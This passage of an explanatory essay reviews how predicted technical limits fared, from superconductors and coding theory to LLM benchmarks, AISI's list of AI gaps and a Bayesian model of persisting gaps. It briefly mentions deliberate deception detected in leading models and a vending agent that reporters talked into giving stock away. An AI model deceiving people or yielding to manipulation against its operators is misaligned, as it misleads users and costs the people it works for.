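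Experiments seemed to support a ceiling, since the record transition temperature stood at about 23 K until 1986. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory then found signs of superconductivity at around 30 K in a copper oxide. In their Nobel lecture, they recall meeting a smaller limit earlier, when adding niobium to another oxide raised its transition temperature to 1.2 K and no further, after which their colleague Gerd Binnig lost interest. Within a year of the copper oxide discovery, other researchers had reached 93 K, and a later copper oxide superconducts up to about 133 K.

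Physicists still disagree about what pairs the electrons in copper oxides, but most doubt that vibrations alone can do it. If they're right, McMillan's formula doesn't cover these materials. The general ceiling has also failed for superconductors that rely on vibrations. Under more than a million atmospheres of pressure, a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen superconducts at about 250 K. Hydrogen atoms vibrate very fast because they are so light, and this raises the first factor in the formula.

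Even the peak at λ = 2 came from McMillan's approximation. In the fuller theory behind his formula, the transition temperature at a given frequency keeps rising as λ grows. Sadovskii (2025), in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*, proposes a ceiling calculated from fundamental physical constants. This ceiling applies to a much broader class of superconductors than McMillan's estimates did, but still only to those that work through vibrations.

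### Two limits on the same channel

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved how fast anyone can send information reliably through a noisy channel. For the most common kind of noise, the maximum rate, or capacity, is:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can therefore carry about 29,900 bits per second. A suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes by adding redundancy to the message, but only below that rate. In Science News, the coding theorist Robert McEliece says the limit would hold "even with infinite computing power". According to LNTwww's *Channel coding theorem and channel capacity*, no code has exceeded it.

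Shannon's proof didn't show how to build a good code that a receiver could decode quickly. One early method was sequential decoding, in which the receiver follows the most likely message bit by bit and backtracks when it starts to look improbable. At low rates, the average work per bit stays constant. Above a certain rate, called the cutoff rate, the searches become so long that the method is impractical, as *From sequential decoding to channel polarization and back again* (2019) explains. The cutoff rate could be as low as half of capacity. Codes repeatedly failed to exceed it, according to MIT News, and many engineers came to regard it as the practical limit.

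Arıkan (2015), in *On the Origin of Polar Coding*, calls this limit, the cutoff rate, "fragile" and shows how easily it changes. If a channel carries four different symbols and loses half of those sent, its capacity is 1 bit per symbol and its cutoff rate is 0.68. Labelling the symbols 00, 01, 10 and 11 and treating the first and second digits as separate messages, each with its own decoder, gives two cutoff rates that add up to 0.83, with no change to the channel.

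The gain comes from shorter searches. After ten lost symbols in a row, a single decoder may have to search 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible continuations, while each of the two decoders has to search at most 2¹⁰ (1,024). Arıkan also cites a theorem that rules out any such gain with only one sequential decoder, no matter how the signal is processed before and after. The cutoff rate was therefore a real limit, but only on receivers with a single sequential decoder.

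In 1993 the French engineers Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, with a colleague, presented turbo codes, in which two fairly simple decoders work on the same message and repeatedly exchange their estimates of each bit. The table, based on figures from *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), shows how much more signal power each method needs than Shannon's minimum.

| Method | Gap to Shannon's limit | Power needed, relative to the minimum |
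|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| NASA's standard code of the 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| Best later code, in simulation | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

The claim met with scoffing, according to Guizzo's *Closing in on the Perfect Code*. An engineer explained to AFCEA, an American military communications association, that people had assumed a decoder must become more complex as it approaches capacity. But in the early 1960s, Robert Gallager of MIT had already invented the family of codes in the table's last row. Computers were then too slow for them, and coding theorists largely forgot them for thirty years. Costello and Forney find it hard to explain why nobody went back to them sooner.

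Experts on Shannon's theorem could still misjudge the limit of a particular channel. In *Modulation for Band-Limited Channels*, Forney, Gallager and colleagues (1984) suggested that 19,200 bits per second was the maximum conceivable rate for telephone modems unless the network improved dramatically, though they added that history gave reason for caution. Ten years later a new standard allowed 28,800, and engineers soon raised that to 33,600.

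Shannon's formula implies that better codes alone couldn't have raised modem speeds to 33,600 bits per second. The lines must have become cleaner, and modems must have used more of the lines' bandwidth. Modems of the 1980s sent 2,400 symbols per second, so 19,200 bits per second would have required 8 bits per symbol and a signal at least 255 times as strong as the noise. The later standard used up to 3,429 symbols per second, so 33,600 bits per second required 9.8 bits per symbol and a signal about 890 times as strong as the noise. Telephone companies had been installing digital equipment in the meantime, so the forecasters' exception may cover part of the change.

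### Processor speeds

For thirty years, each new generation of computer chips had smaller transistors that switched faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses to switch is:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and voltage, its capacitance halves, the square of its voltage falls to a quarter, and its frequency can double. The transistor then uses a quarter of the power in a quarter of the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. If they halve the dimensions and double the frequency but keep the voltage the same, the heat per square millimetre quadruples.

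The voltage couldn't keep falling because transistors leak current even when they are off. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor leaks about ten times as much for every 60 millivolts engineers take off its switching threshold. This relationship comes from the electrons' thermal energy, so better manufacturing doesn't remove it.

In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that if trends continued, chips would produce heat as densely as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. The industry avoided this by giving up on rapid increases in clock speed. Intel's fastest processors went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3,800 megahertz in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6,000 megahertz.

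Transistors still kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip, so programs that could divide their work continued to speed up. Experimental transistors that work by quantum tunnelling have beaten the 60-millivolt figure in laboratories, so the limit comes from the conventional transistor design. It has lasted for two decades because nobody has found a commercial replacement for that design.

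### Solar cells

William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated in 1961 how much sunlight a solar cell can turn into electricity. A cell absorbs only photons (particles of light) with more energy than a threshold that depends on its material. For silicon the threshold is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV), so a photon of 0.9 eV passes through. A photon of 2.5 eV frees one electron, but the 1.4 eV above the threshold turns into heat.

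A lower threshold catches more photons but wastes more of each one's energy. At the best compromise, a cell could convert about 33.7% of ordinary sunlight, and the best cells made from a single light-absorbing material are still several percentage points below that.

Tandem cells stack one material on top of another. If the upper layer has a threshold of 1.7 eV, it wastes only 0.8 eV of the 2.5 eV photon and lets weaker photons through to the silicon below. In 2025 the Chinese company LONGi reported a tandem cell that was 34.85% efficient. Shockley and Queisser's limit still holds for the cells they analysed, just as the limit of solid silica still holds for solid fibre. Tandem cells have their own limit, which rises as engineers add layers and approaches about 68% in ordinary sunlight.

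### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s, manufacturers and governments expected supersonic airliners to take over long routes. Some economists and campaigners predicted that the planes would lose money. Concorde began scheduled flights at twice the speed of sound in 1976, but only 14 flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003.

Concorde was physically possible, but drag made it expensive to fly. At cruising speed, its wings produced about seven times as much lift as drag, compared with about 17 times for a Boeing 747, so it needed more than twice the thrust for each tonne of weight. An Atlantic crossing used nearly a tonne of fuel per seat, and the price of oil rose steeply before passenger service began. Many countries also banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

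The critics were right because too few passengers would pay that much to save three or four hours. The American company Boom flew a supersonic test aircraft in January 2025 and plans to build an airliner. If the airliner succeeds, it will be because costs, rules or customers have changed.

### Does a pattern survive?

One might expect predicted limits to hold if they apply to every possible device and to fall if they assume present components. The table compares what each argument covered with the outcome.

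| Predicted limit | What the argument covered | Stated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying machines | Scaled-up copies with rigid wings | 1901 | Passed in 1903 |
| Translation | Programs with knowledge supplied by people | 1960 | Mostly passed by the late 2010s |
| Superconductors | Certain classes of metal and alloy | 1968 | General version passed in 1986–87 |
| Cutoff rate | A single sequential decoder | 1960s | Passed in practice in 1993 |
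| Telephone modems | The lines of the time | 1984 | Passed in 1994 |
| Channel capacity | Every code on a given channel | 1948 | Holds |
| Solar cells | One light-absorbing material | 1961 | Holds, but tandem cells bypass it |
| Processor speed | Ordinary silicon transistors | 2001 | Largely holds |
| Supersonic travel | Airliners at the prices of the time | About 1970 | Holds so far |

The simple pattern fits Shannon's theorem and the first five cases. It doesn't fit processor speed or supersonic travel, where the limit has lasted for decades even though the argument for it depended on the components or prices of the time. In both cases, people had a good enough alternative, so engineers had less reason to attack the limit directly. Computer buyers accepted more processors instead of faster ones, and most travellers preferred cheap tickets to short flights.

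There is also an exception in the other direction. In his 1901 article, Newcomb noted that the nature of light limits what a microscope can show, and concluded that a single molecule "could never be made known to us by any process whatever". The law of optics was sound, but it applied only to instruments that form images with light in the usual way. Electron microscopes passed the limit in the 1930s. In the 1980s Binnig helped to invent the scanning tunnelling microscope, which scans a surface with a fine needle and can show individual atoms.

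The range of cases an argument covers is therefore a better guide to whether a limit will hold than how broadly the limit is stated. Newcomb and Bar-Hillel wrote as if they had covered every possible machine, but their arguments covered only the kinds they could picture. Readers stretched the perceptron theorems and the calculated limits on lithography in the same way. McMillan named the classes of material his limit applied to, but other people left them out.

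An argument with a narrow scope can still be right for long enough to matter. The limits that fell lasted from two to almost sixty years, and someone choosing equipment for the next five years would usually have done well to respect them. The Wrights' flight, the case people mention most often, is the exception.

### Which stories survive

A failed prediction of impossibility makes a better story than a correct one. Suppose experts predict 100 limits, of which 80 hold and 20 fall, and writers retell half of the failed predictions but only one in twenty of the correct ones. Readers then hear about ten failed predictions and four correct ones, and conclude that such predictions are wrong about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

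Within a few years, Newcomb's error about flying machines was a standard anecdote. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, written after Harry Atwood flew that route in 1911, said Newcomb had branded the flying machine a "mechanical absurdity". But the passage it quoted referred only to known substances, known machines and known forces. In 1903 Newcomb had also written that his pessimism was not "a necessary conclusion from any past experience".

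Some of his predictions were right, though people rarely retell them. In the 1901 article he calculated that an airship would need about a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same weight and would meet a hundred times the resistance. He concluded that engineers might build one but that it would never become an ordinary way to carry passengers and freight. Airships did carry passengers for a few decades, but aeroplanes replaced them. Congress had also paid for an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. Scientists had called the idea absurd, and he was right to defend them.

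Abandoned projects distort the record in the other direction. Henderson warned that predicted limits can be self-fulfilling, since a limit can seem to hold because people believed it and stopped trying to pass it. If nobody had returned to Gallager's codes or invented turbo codes, engineers might still cite the cutoff rate as a limit that had stood for sixty years. A fair count would separate limits that survived serious attempts to pass them from limits that nobody tested.

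Systematic studies of technology forecasts avoid some of these problems by collecting many predictions and checking them all. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods and looked less far ahead. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts put events too late about as often as too early, which is evidence against the common belief that forecasters are nearly always too optimistic or too cautious.

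In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked 1990s predictions about military technology in 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, and found large differences between forecasts about handling information and forecasts about physical effects such as firepower. Long-range forecasting can therefore work, at least in a field whose specialists know what is already under development.

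Both studies mainly cover predictions that a technology will arrive, and neither gives the share of predicted limits that held. To estimate that share, researchers would have to collect claims of impossibility, including dull ones, from old journals and reports without knowing how the claims turned out. They would then have to record exactly which class of systems each claim covered, because readers can disagree about whether a vague claim held.

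## How have claimed limits of language models fared, and which gaps remain?

Newcomb's claim about flying machines was easy to score once a machine had flown. Claims about LLMs are harder to score, because many concern "understanding" or "intelligence" and don't name a task, so both sides can say they were right. To be scored fairly, a claim must name a task that somebody can set, a kind of system that will supposedly fail at it and, ideally, a deadline. Some critics and some optimists have been this specific.

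### Tests that critics set

The computer scientist Hector Levesque invented the Winograd schemas, such as the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, in 2011. He thought a machine would need common sense to work out what the pronouns referred to. Each schema has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018. A year later the model RoBERTa reached 90.1%, close to human accuracy.

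In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues accepted that machines had passed the test. Their team included Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of LLMs. People still disagree about what the result proved, because a system can exploit clues in the sentences, such as words that often occur together. Researchers therefore built WinoGrande, a larger set of sentences from which they tried to filter out such clues. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it in 2023, compared with 94% for people, so word associations probably explain only part of the success.

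In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people stranded on different islands. When a bear attacks one of them and she asks what to do with her sticks, the octopus can't help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a similar request and got useless replies. GPT-2 also couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could.

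GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year, had also learned only by predicting text. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so language models have now passed both tests. The argument about meaning is harder to judge because it doesn't imply that models will fail at any particular task. Bender still holds that fluent answers aren't evidence of understanding.

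In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He believed that no text in the world explained this. Within about a year, GPT-3.5, a text-only model, could correctly say what would happen to the object. Most of its training text dated from before the interview, so its training data probably didn't include LeCun's own explanation. LeCun may still be right that text contains too little information about the physical world, but this example no longer supports that claim.

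In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made an unusually clear bet with a reader that image generators would be able to follow descriptions that combine several things by June 2025. To win, he needed three of five such pictures to come out right, with ten attempts at each. One was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The models of the time tended to put the key in the wrong place. Alexander claimed victory after three months but withdrew the claim when readers objected to his generous judging. He claimed victory again in July 2025, based on an OpenAI model released that spring. The descriptions had been public for three years by then, so new ones would have made a stricter test.

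### Was there a wall?

Marcus set out a longer list of doubts in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He and Davis had given GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drank the mixture and died. Marcus suggested that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns. He cited research in which larger models had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and said neural networks still struggled with arithmetic.

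The title's claim can't be judged true or false, because Marcus didn't specify what would count as a wall. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people at most mental work. That claim is still unresolved. The more specific doubts have fared worse. Models have improved enormously at reasoning and common sense, and GPT-6.1 Sol's near-perfect score on Mohsenvand's long calculations mostly refutes the complaint about arithmetic. Truthfulness is a partial exception, since models still hallucinate. Marcus can also reply that much of the progress came from training with rewards, longer reasoning and tools, which his essay didn't rule out.

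In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus conceded that developers had fixed many individual mistakes. He maintained that the cause remained, because the models had no representation of how events unfold over time, and he gave new word problems that the models got wrong. Looking for a common cause behind many errors is reasonable, but no number of corrections can refute a claim like this unless it also implies something measurable, such as a high error rate on newly written problems.

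A few months after the essay, Marcus made his doubts easier to test by offering Elon Musk a bet that AI would not do five things by 2029: understand films, understand novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description, or turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet, but anyone can score the predictions at the deadline.

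### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have made bad predictions too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus pointed out in Nautilus that by 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist. One reason was that the software looked mainly at images and made little use of the patient's written history. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

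Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and it had none. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun blamed the lack of self-driving cars on slow learning. He said a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while millions of hours of simulated practice had not taught a car to drive properly. But by then Waymo had been carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver for more than a year, and it has since expanded to other cities. Its cars also rely on detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, so they don't show that machines learn as efficiently as teenagers, but a car doesn't need to learn that efficiently to be useful to passengers.

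One optimistic forecast has held up better. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that within a few years, computers that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Chatbots now do both, though not always well, but his claim that they would think is too vague to score.

| Claim | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving Winograd schemas takes common sense | 2011 | Machines passed the test in 2019, but its meaning is disputed |
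| Deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years | 2016 | Wrong on timing |
| Tesla will have a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | Wrong |
| No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | 2020 | Wrong within the year |
| No text-trained model will learn that objects move with a table | 2022 | Wrong by about 2023 |
| Scaling is faltering on reasoning and common sense | 2022 | Wrong about later models, though scaling was only part of the reason |
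| Deep learning is hitting a wall | 2022 | Too vague to score |
| Image models will follow complex descriptions by June 2025 | 2022 | Right, after an early dispute |
| AI will not do five named tasks by 2029 | 2022 | Open |

In the table, language models soon succeeded on the critics' most precise examples, while broader claims about meaning or general intelligence remain unresolved. Because these are famous cases, they can't show how often such claims fail in general.

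### From near zero to near 100%

Benchmarks provide a more regular record. In 2019 the engineer François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. A solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but GPT-3 scored zero. The ARC Prize Foundation later released two more versions, each intended to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time. ARC-AGI-2 has more complicated grids, and ARC-AGI-3 is the set of interactive games where the harness so strongly affected GPT-6 Astra's score.

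| Benchmark | Best score at or near launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (2020) | 75.7% in December 2024, 98% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (March 2025) | About 85% in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30% in July 2026, 62.7% in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set |

The FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the set and dropped seven problems between the two tests. If no model had solved those seven, dropping them would raise a score of 5% only to about 6%. The corrections could have raised it further if some early answers had been wrongly marked incorrect, but this is unlikely to explain much of a rise to 97.6%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had later solved the last problem in the tier that no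 AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

People draw opposite conclusions from the ARC scores. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took more than four years to rise from zero to 75.7%, while scores on its two successors rose from near zero to well over 50% in less than a year, even though each version was meant to be harder. Optimists conclude that models now overcome supposed limits faster. Sceptics can reply that models started near zero on every new version, although people found all three manageable. If the models had acquired a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, it should have carried over from one version to the next. The later gains may partly reflect developers' efforts to do well on a famous test.

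Both readings can be partly right. The scores are strong evidence against a fixed limit on such puzzles, but much weaker evidence that a model will handle a new kind of problem that has no benchmark yet.

### What was missing in September 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, offers a broader list of gaps. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues asked what AI systems lacked, as of September 2025, to automate most mental work. AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, describes six areas of limitation. AISI mostly interviewed experts who thought further scaling of LLMs might be enough to automate such work, so the list may omit obstacles that other researchers consider more basic.

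One area is work that is hard to check. Developers can easily reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but not for a good business strategy, whose results come late and are hard to trace to any one decision. AISI suggests watching for models to win officially judged competitions whose entries no program can grade, such as essay prizes.

Kirgis and colleagues published a small test of this kind in July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result fits AISI's account. The agents could manage work that gives quick feedback, such as writing and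 running code, but couldn't satisfy experts who judged the research as a whole.

AISI extrapolated METR's trend in time horizons, which were then doubling about every seven months, and projected that models would complete month-long software tasks at 50% reliability by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026 puts progress ahead of that schedule. A working month of 167 hours is about 3.4 doublings away, which would take about two years at the old rate. AISI also wanted to know whether the trend holds outside software, but we can't tell from METR's figures.

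Complex environments bring interruptions, other people and conflicting priorities. AISI's main example was Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a Claude model run a vending business in its office and the business failed to make a profit. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models, with better tools and stricter procedures, had largely stopped the losses. But that month a similar machine faced a much harder test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where it lost hundreds of dollars after reporters set out to cheat it and talked it into giving stock away.

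Reliability has improved, but errors remain hard to spot, as they were in the long sums. AISI adds that a false statement doesn't always mean the model lacks ability. It may come from the reward for guessing or from deliberate deception, which researchers have detected in several leading models.

Most of the experts AISI interviewed also considered the failure to produce original scientific insights a major shortcoming. Systems that wrote scientific papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. The most striking new evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

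A Lean check establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians still have to read the manuscripts to check that the formal statement matches the one in the text, and to judge whether the result is new or interesting. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs may contain errors. If even a small share of the results turns out to be correct and important, it will be hard to maintain that LLMs can't produce original mathematics. But results are easier to check in mathematics than in any other science, so success there is weak evidence about what LLMs can do in biology or economics, where testing a new idea may take years of experiments.

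### Learning after deployment

The remaining area on AISI's list is adaptability, or learning on the job. A new employee learns which customers pay late and whom to ask about the old database. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so nothing that happens at work changes the model itself. Some of AISI's experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release.

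The simplest substitute is to put the experience into the model's context, which works better than one might expect. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, although its parameters had not changed. ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence, because a player must learn each game's rules during play.

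A job involves much more text than a grammar book. Suppose an employee reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens. A million-token context would be full after 37 working days. At $5 per million tokens, 100 requests a day that each use the whole context would cost $500 a day, though companies charge less for text a model has already processed. Models also become less accurate at combining facts scattered across a very long context.

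The usual answer is to have the model keep notes and search them. Notes save space, but the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter. If it misinterprets something in the first week, it may write the mistake into its notes and repeat it for months.

The other option is to change the parameters, for example by training the model every night on the day's work. But a network stores different facts and skills in the same parameters, so training on new material can damage what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the training reduces the damage but adds to the cost, and a separately trained copy for every customer costs more than one shared model.

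*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), which AISI mentions as a possible sign of progress, is one attempt to improve this process. The model reads a passage and writes its own study notes, such as restatements of the facts and their implications. Software trains the model on these notes, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. The researchers rewarded the model for notes that led to better answers, so it learned to write more useful ones. Accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

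Those who think present methods will be enough argue that only the system as a whole has to learn, not the model itself. A company could combine a long context, searchable notes and a training run every few months. It could also train a specialised model for each new task, if that became cheap enough. They see forgetting and cost as engineering problems, and point out that people rely on written records too.

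Those who think a new method is needed compare an LLM to a brilliant colleague who can't form new memories and has to read a diary every morning. The diary can contain customers' names, but reading about a skill is a poor substitute for practising it. The problem gets worse when facts depend on one another. An engineer who has worked on a large program for a year has hundreds of connected ideas about how it fits together, none of which are on the internet. The critics doubt that a model can hold all of these in its context and reason about them as quickly as the engineer can.

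In his 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun called continual learning useful in practice but not fundamental. He expected it to become easy, useless or obsolete once machines could learn good models of the world.

The benchmarks AISI lists, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, mainly test whether a system can recall and use information from long conversations, so a high score would not show that it can learn a skill. A better test would give a system a hundred days of work in an unfamiliar organisation, then compare its performance on the last day, both with and without its accumulated notes, to its performance on the first. If it improved as much as a new employee would, and needed the notes to do so, present methods would be enough for that job. The lack of such systems on the market is weak evidence either way, because companies have another reason to keep a model fixed. A model that changes after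 release may no longer behave as it did in safety tests.

### Are present methods enough?

People who expect present methods to close these gaps argue that each gap has a plausible remedy. When work is hard to check, models can grade it against detailed criteria, and competitive games produce a winner without an examiner. Training in many different environments could teach general habits, such as planning and checking, that carry over to long tasks. Heitmann and colleagues found that more computing power had driven much of the progress on the limitations they listed, though they were unsure how much future progress would need new research ideas. If present methods fall short, models that excel only at programming and mathematics could still help people find the missing method, because AI research consists largely of those two activities.

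Erdil is optimistic for a different reason. He argues from the example of the human brain that three things are enough for human-level ability: the computation a brain performs by age 30 (about 10²⁴ operations), as much data as a person encounters, and a learning algorithm compact enough for our genes to specify in under 100 megabytes. Developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, so he infers that their algorithms must be worse than the brain's in many areas.

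Erdil then estimates how soon developers might find a good enough algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between those figures and 10⁴⁵, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of success. He halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model, then suggests that the true chance is significantly higher, because extra computing can make up for a worse algorithm. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and nobody knows whether that is reasonable. But it shows that one can expect rapid progress without believing that present methods are sufficient.

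LeCun's case for a different approach starts from how much a machine can learn from each example. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he pointed out that training with rewards gives the machine only an occasional number, and labelling a picture with one of 1,000 categories gives it less than 10 bits. Predicting what happens next in a video could give it far more, because the video contains the answer in great detail. Prediction works well for text because a network can give a probability to every word in a dictionary of perhaps 100,000, but it can't list every possible next scene in a video.

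He proposes that the machine turn each clip into a compact description, leaving out unpredictable details, and learn to predict the next description from the last. It could then predict the results of several actions and choose the best without first trying them. According to Storyboard18, his preferred design is V-JEPA, which learns from video and spatial data. Quartz illustrates the weakness he sees in current systems with a generated video in which someone puts down a cup of coffee and picks it up a minute later, by which time the cup may have changed colour, moved or vanished.

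Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbols and explicit rules. A program given the rule x = y + 2 can apply it to any value of y, but a network that has learned from examples may go wrong on values unlike those it has seen. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took the failures of reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi as further evidence of this. He and LeCun disagree on the remedy. LeCun has said he doesn't know how to make logical reasoning compatible with efficient learning. Marcus writes in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun dismissed his early criticism of LLMs as a "rearguard action".

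Other sceptics argue that training with rewards can only strengthen solutions that the model already finds occasionally. They think it therefore produces reliable tools for particular tasks, and that each increase in task length requires much more computing. They don't expect the model to learn a general method for staying on course through any long project.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Many current systems let an LLM run programs, search databases or check proofs in Lean. Marcus could call this the hybrid approach he has long recommended, while a developer could call it an LLM with tools. If such a system eventually does most mental work, both sides can say they were right unless they agree beforehand on what counts as a new approach.

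These views lead to some different predictions that can be measured. If present methods are enough, models that get better at mathematics and programming should also get better at research judgement and strategy, without separate training for each, and each generation of models should start with higher scores on new benchmarks. Critics of training with rewards expect progress to stay concentrated in tasks whose results are easy to check, and scores to keep falling back towards zero when new kinds of task are introduced. Marcus expects errors on unfamiliar cases to persist until developers build explicit rules into the system. LeCun's view implies that systems trained on video will overtake LLMs at predicting physical events and controlling robots, with much less practice.

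## How much should a forecaster update when a gap persists or closes?

Critics and optimists often accept the same test results and still disagree about LLMs, because they disagree about how much each result should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives a consistent way to decide. A forecaster starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the new evidence. They then estimate two likelihoods, the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule combines the prior and the likelihoods into a posterior, the probability the forecaster should give the claim after seeing the evidence.

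### Four years without success

Suppose a forecaster is tracking one gap, such as that no LLM-based system learns an unfamiliar job as well as a new employee does. Let q be the prior probability that the gap is lasting, meaning that no system of that class will ever close it. Assume that a temporary gap closes at a constant hazard rate, h, per year. Half of all temporary gaps then close within about 1.4 years if h = 0.5, and within about 7 years if h = 0.1.

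A temporary gap is still open after t years with probability e^(−ht), while a lasting one is certain to be open. After t years without success, Bayes' rule therefore gives:

probability that the gap is lasting = q / (q + (1 − q) × e^(−ht))

With q = 0.3 and h = 0.5, a temporary gap has a 37% chance of surviving for two years. If the gap does survive that long, the probability that it is fundamental rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.37), or about 0.54.

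| Years without success | Posterior if h = 0.5 | Posterior if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 34% |
| 4 | 76% | 39% |
| 8 | 96% | 49% |

Four years of failure are strong evidence of a permanent gap to a forecaster who expected quick success, but weak evidence to one who expected a long wait. Even so, their forecasts for the near future may be similar. After four years, the forecaster who expected quick success (h = 0.5) gives a 24% chance that the gap is temporary and, if it is, a 63% chance that it closes in the next two years, or 15% overall. The forecaster who expected a long wait gives 61% and 18%, or 11% overall. The overall chances are close enough that a company with a two-year plan can mostly ignore the disagreement about whether the gap will ever close.

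In practice nobody knows h. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that the gap is lasting, 35% that it is temporary with h = 0.5, and 35% that it is temporary with h = 0.1. After four years without success, these probabilities become 52%, 8% and 40%. The forecaster can nearly rule out a temporary gap with the higher h, but has learned much less about whether the gap is lasting or temporary with the lower h.

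### Counting effort

The formula assumes that each year contains about the same amount of serious work. If only a tenth as many people work on the problem as the forecaster assumed when choosing h, four calendar years count as 0.4 years of effort, and the posterior at h = 0.5 is 34% instead of 76%. If nobody works on it, t stays at zero and the prior doesn't change. For example, the long neglect of Gallager's codes was not evidence that they couldn't come close to Shannon's limit.

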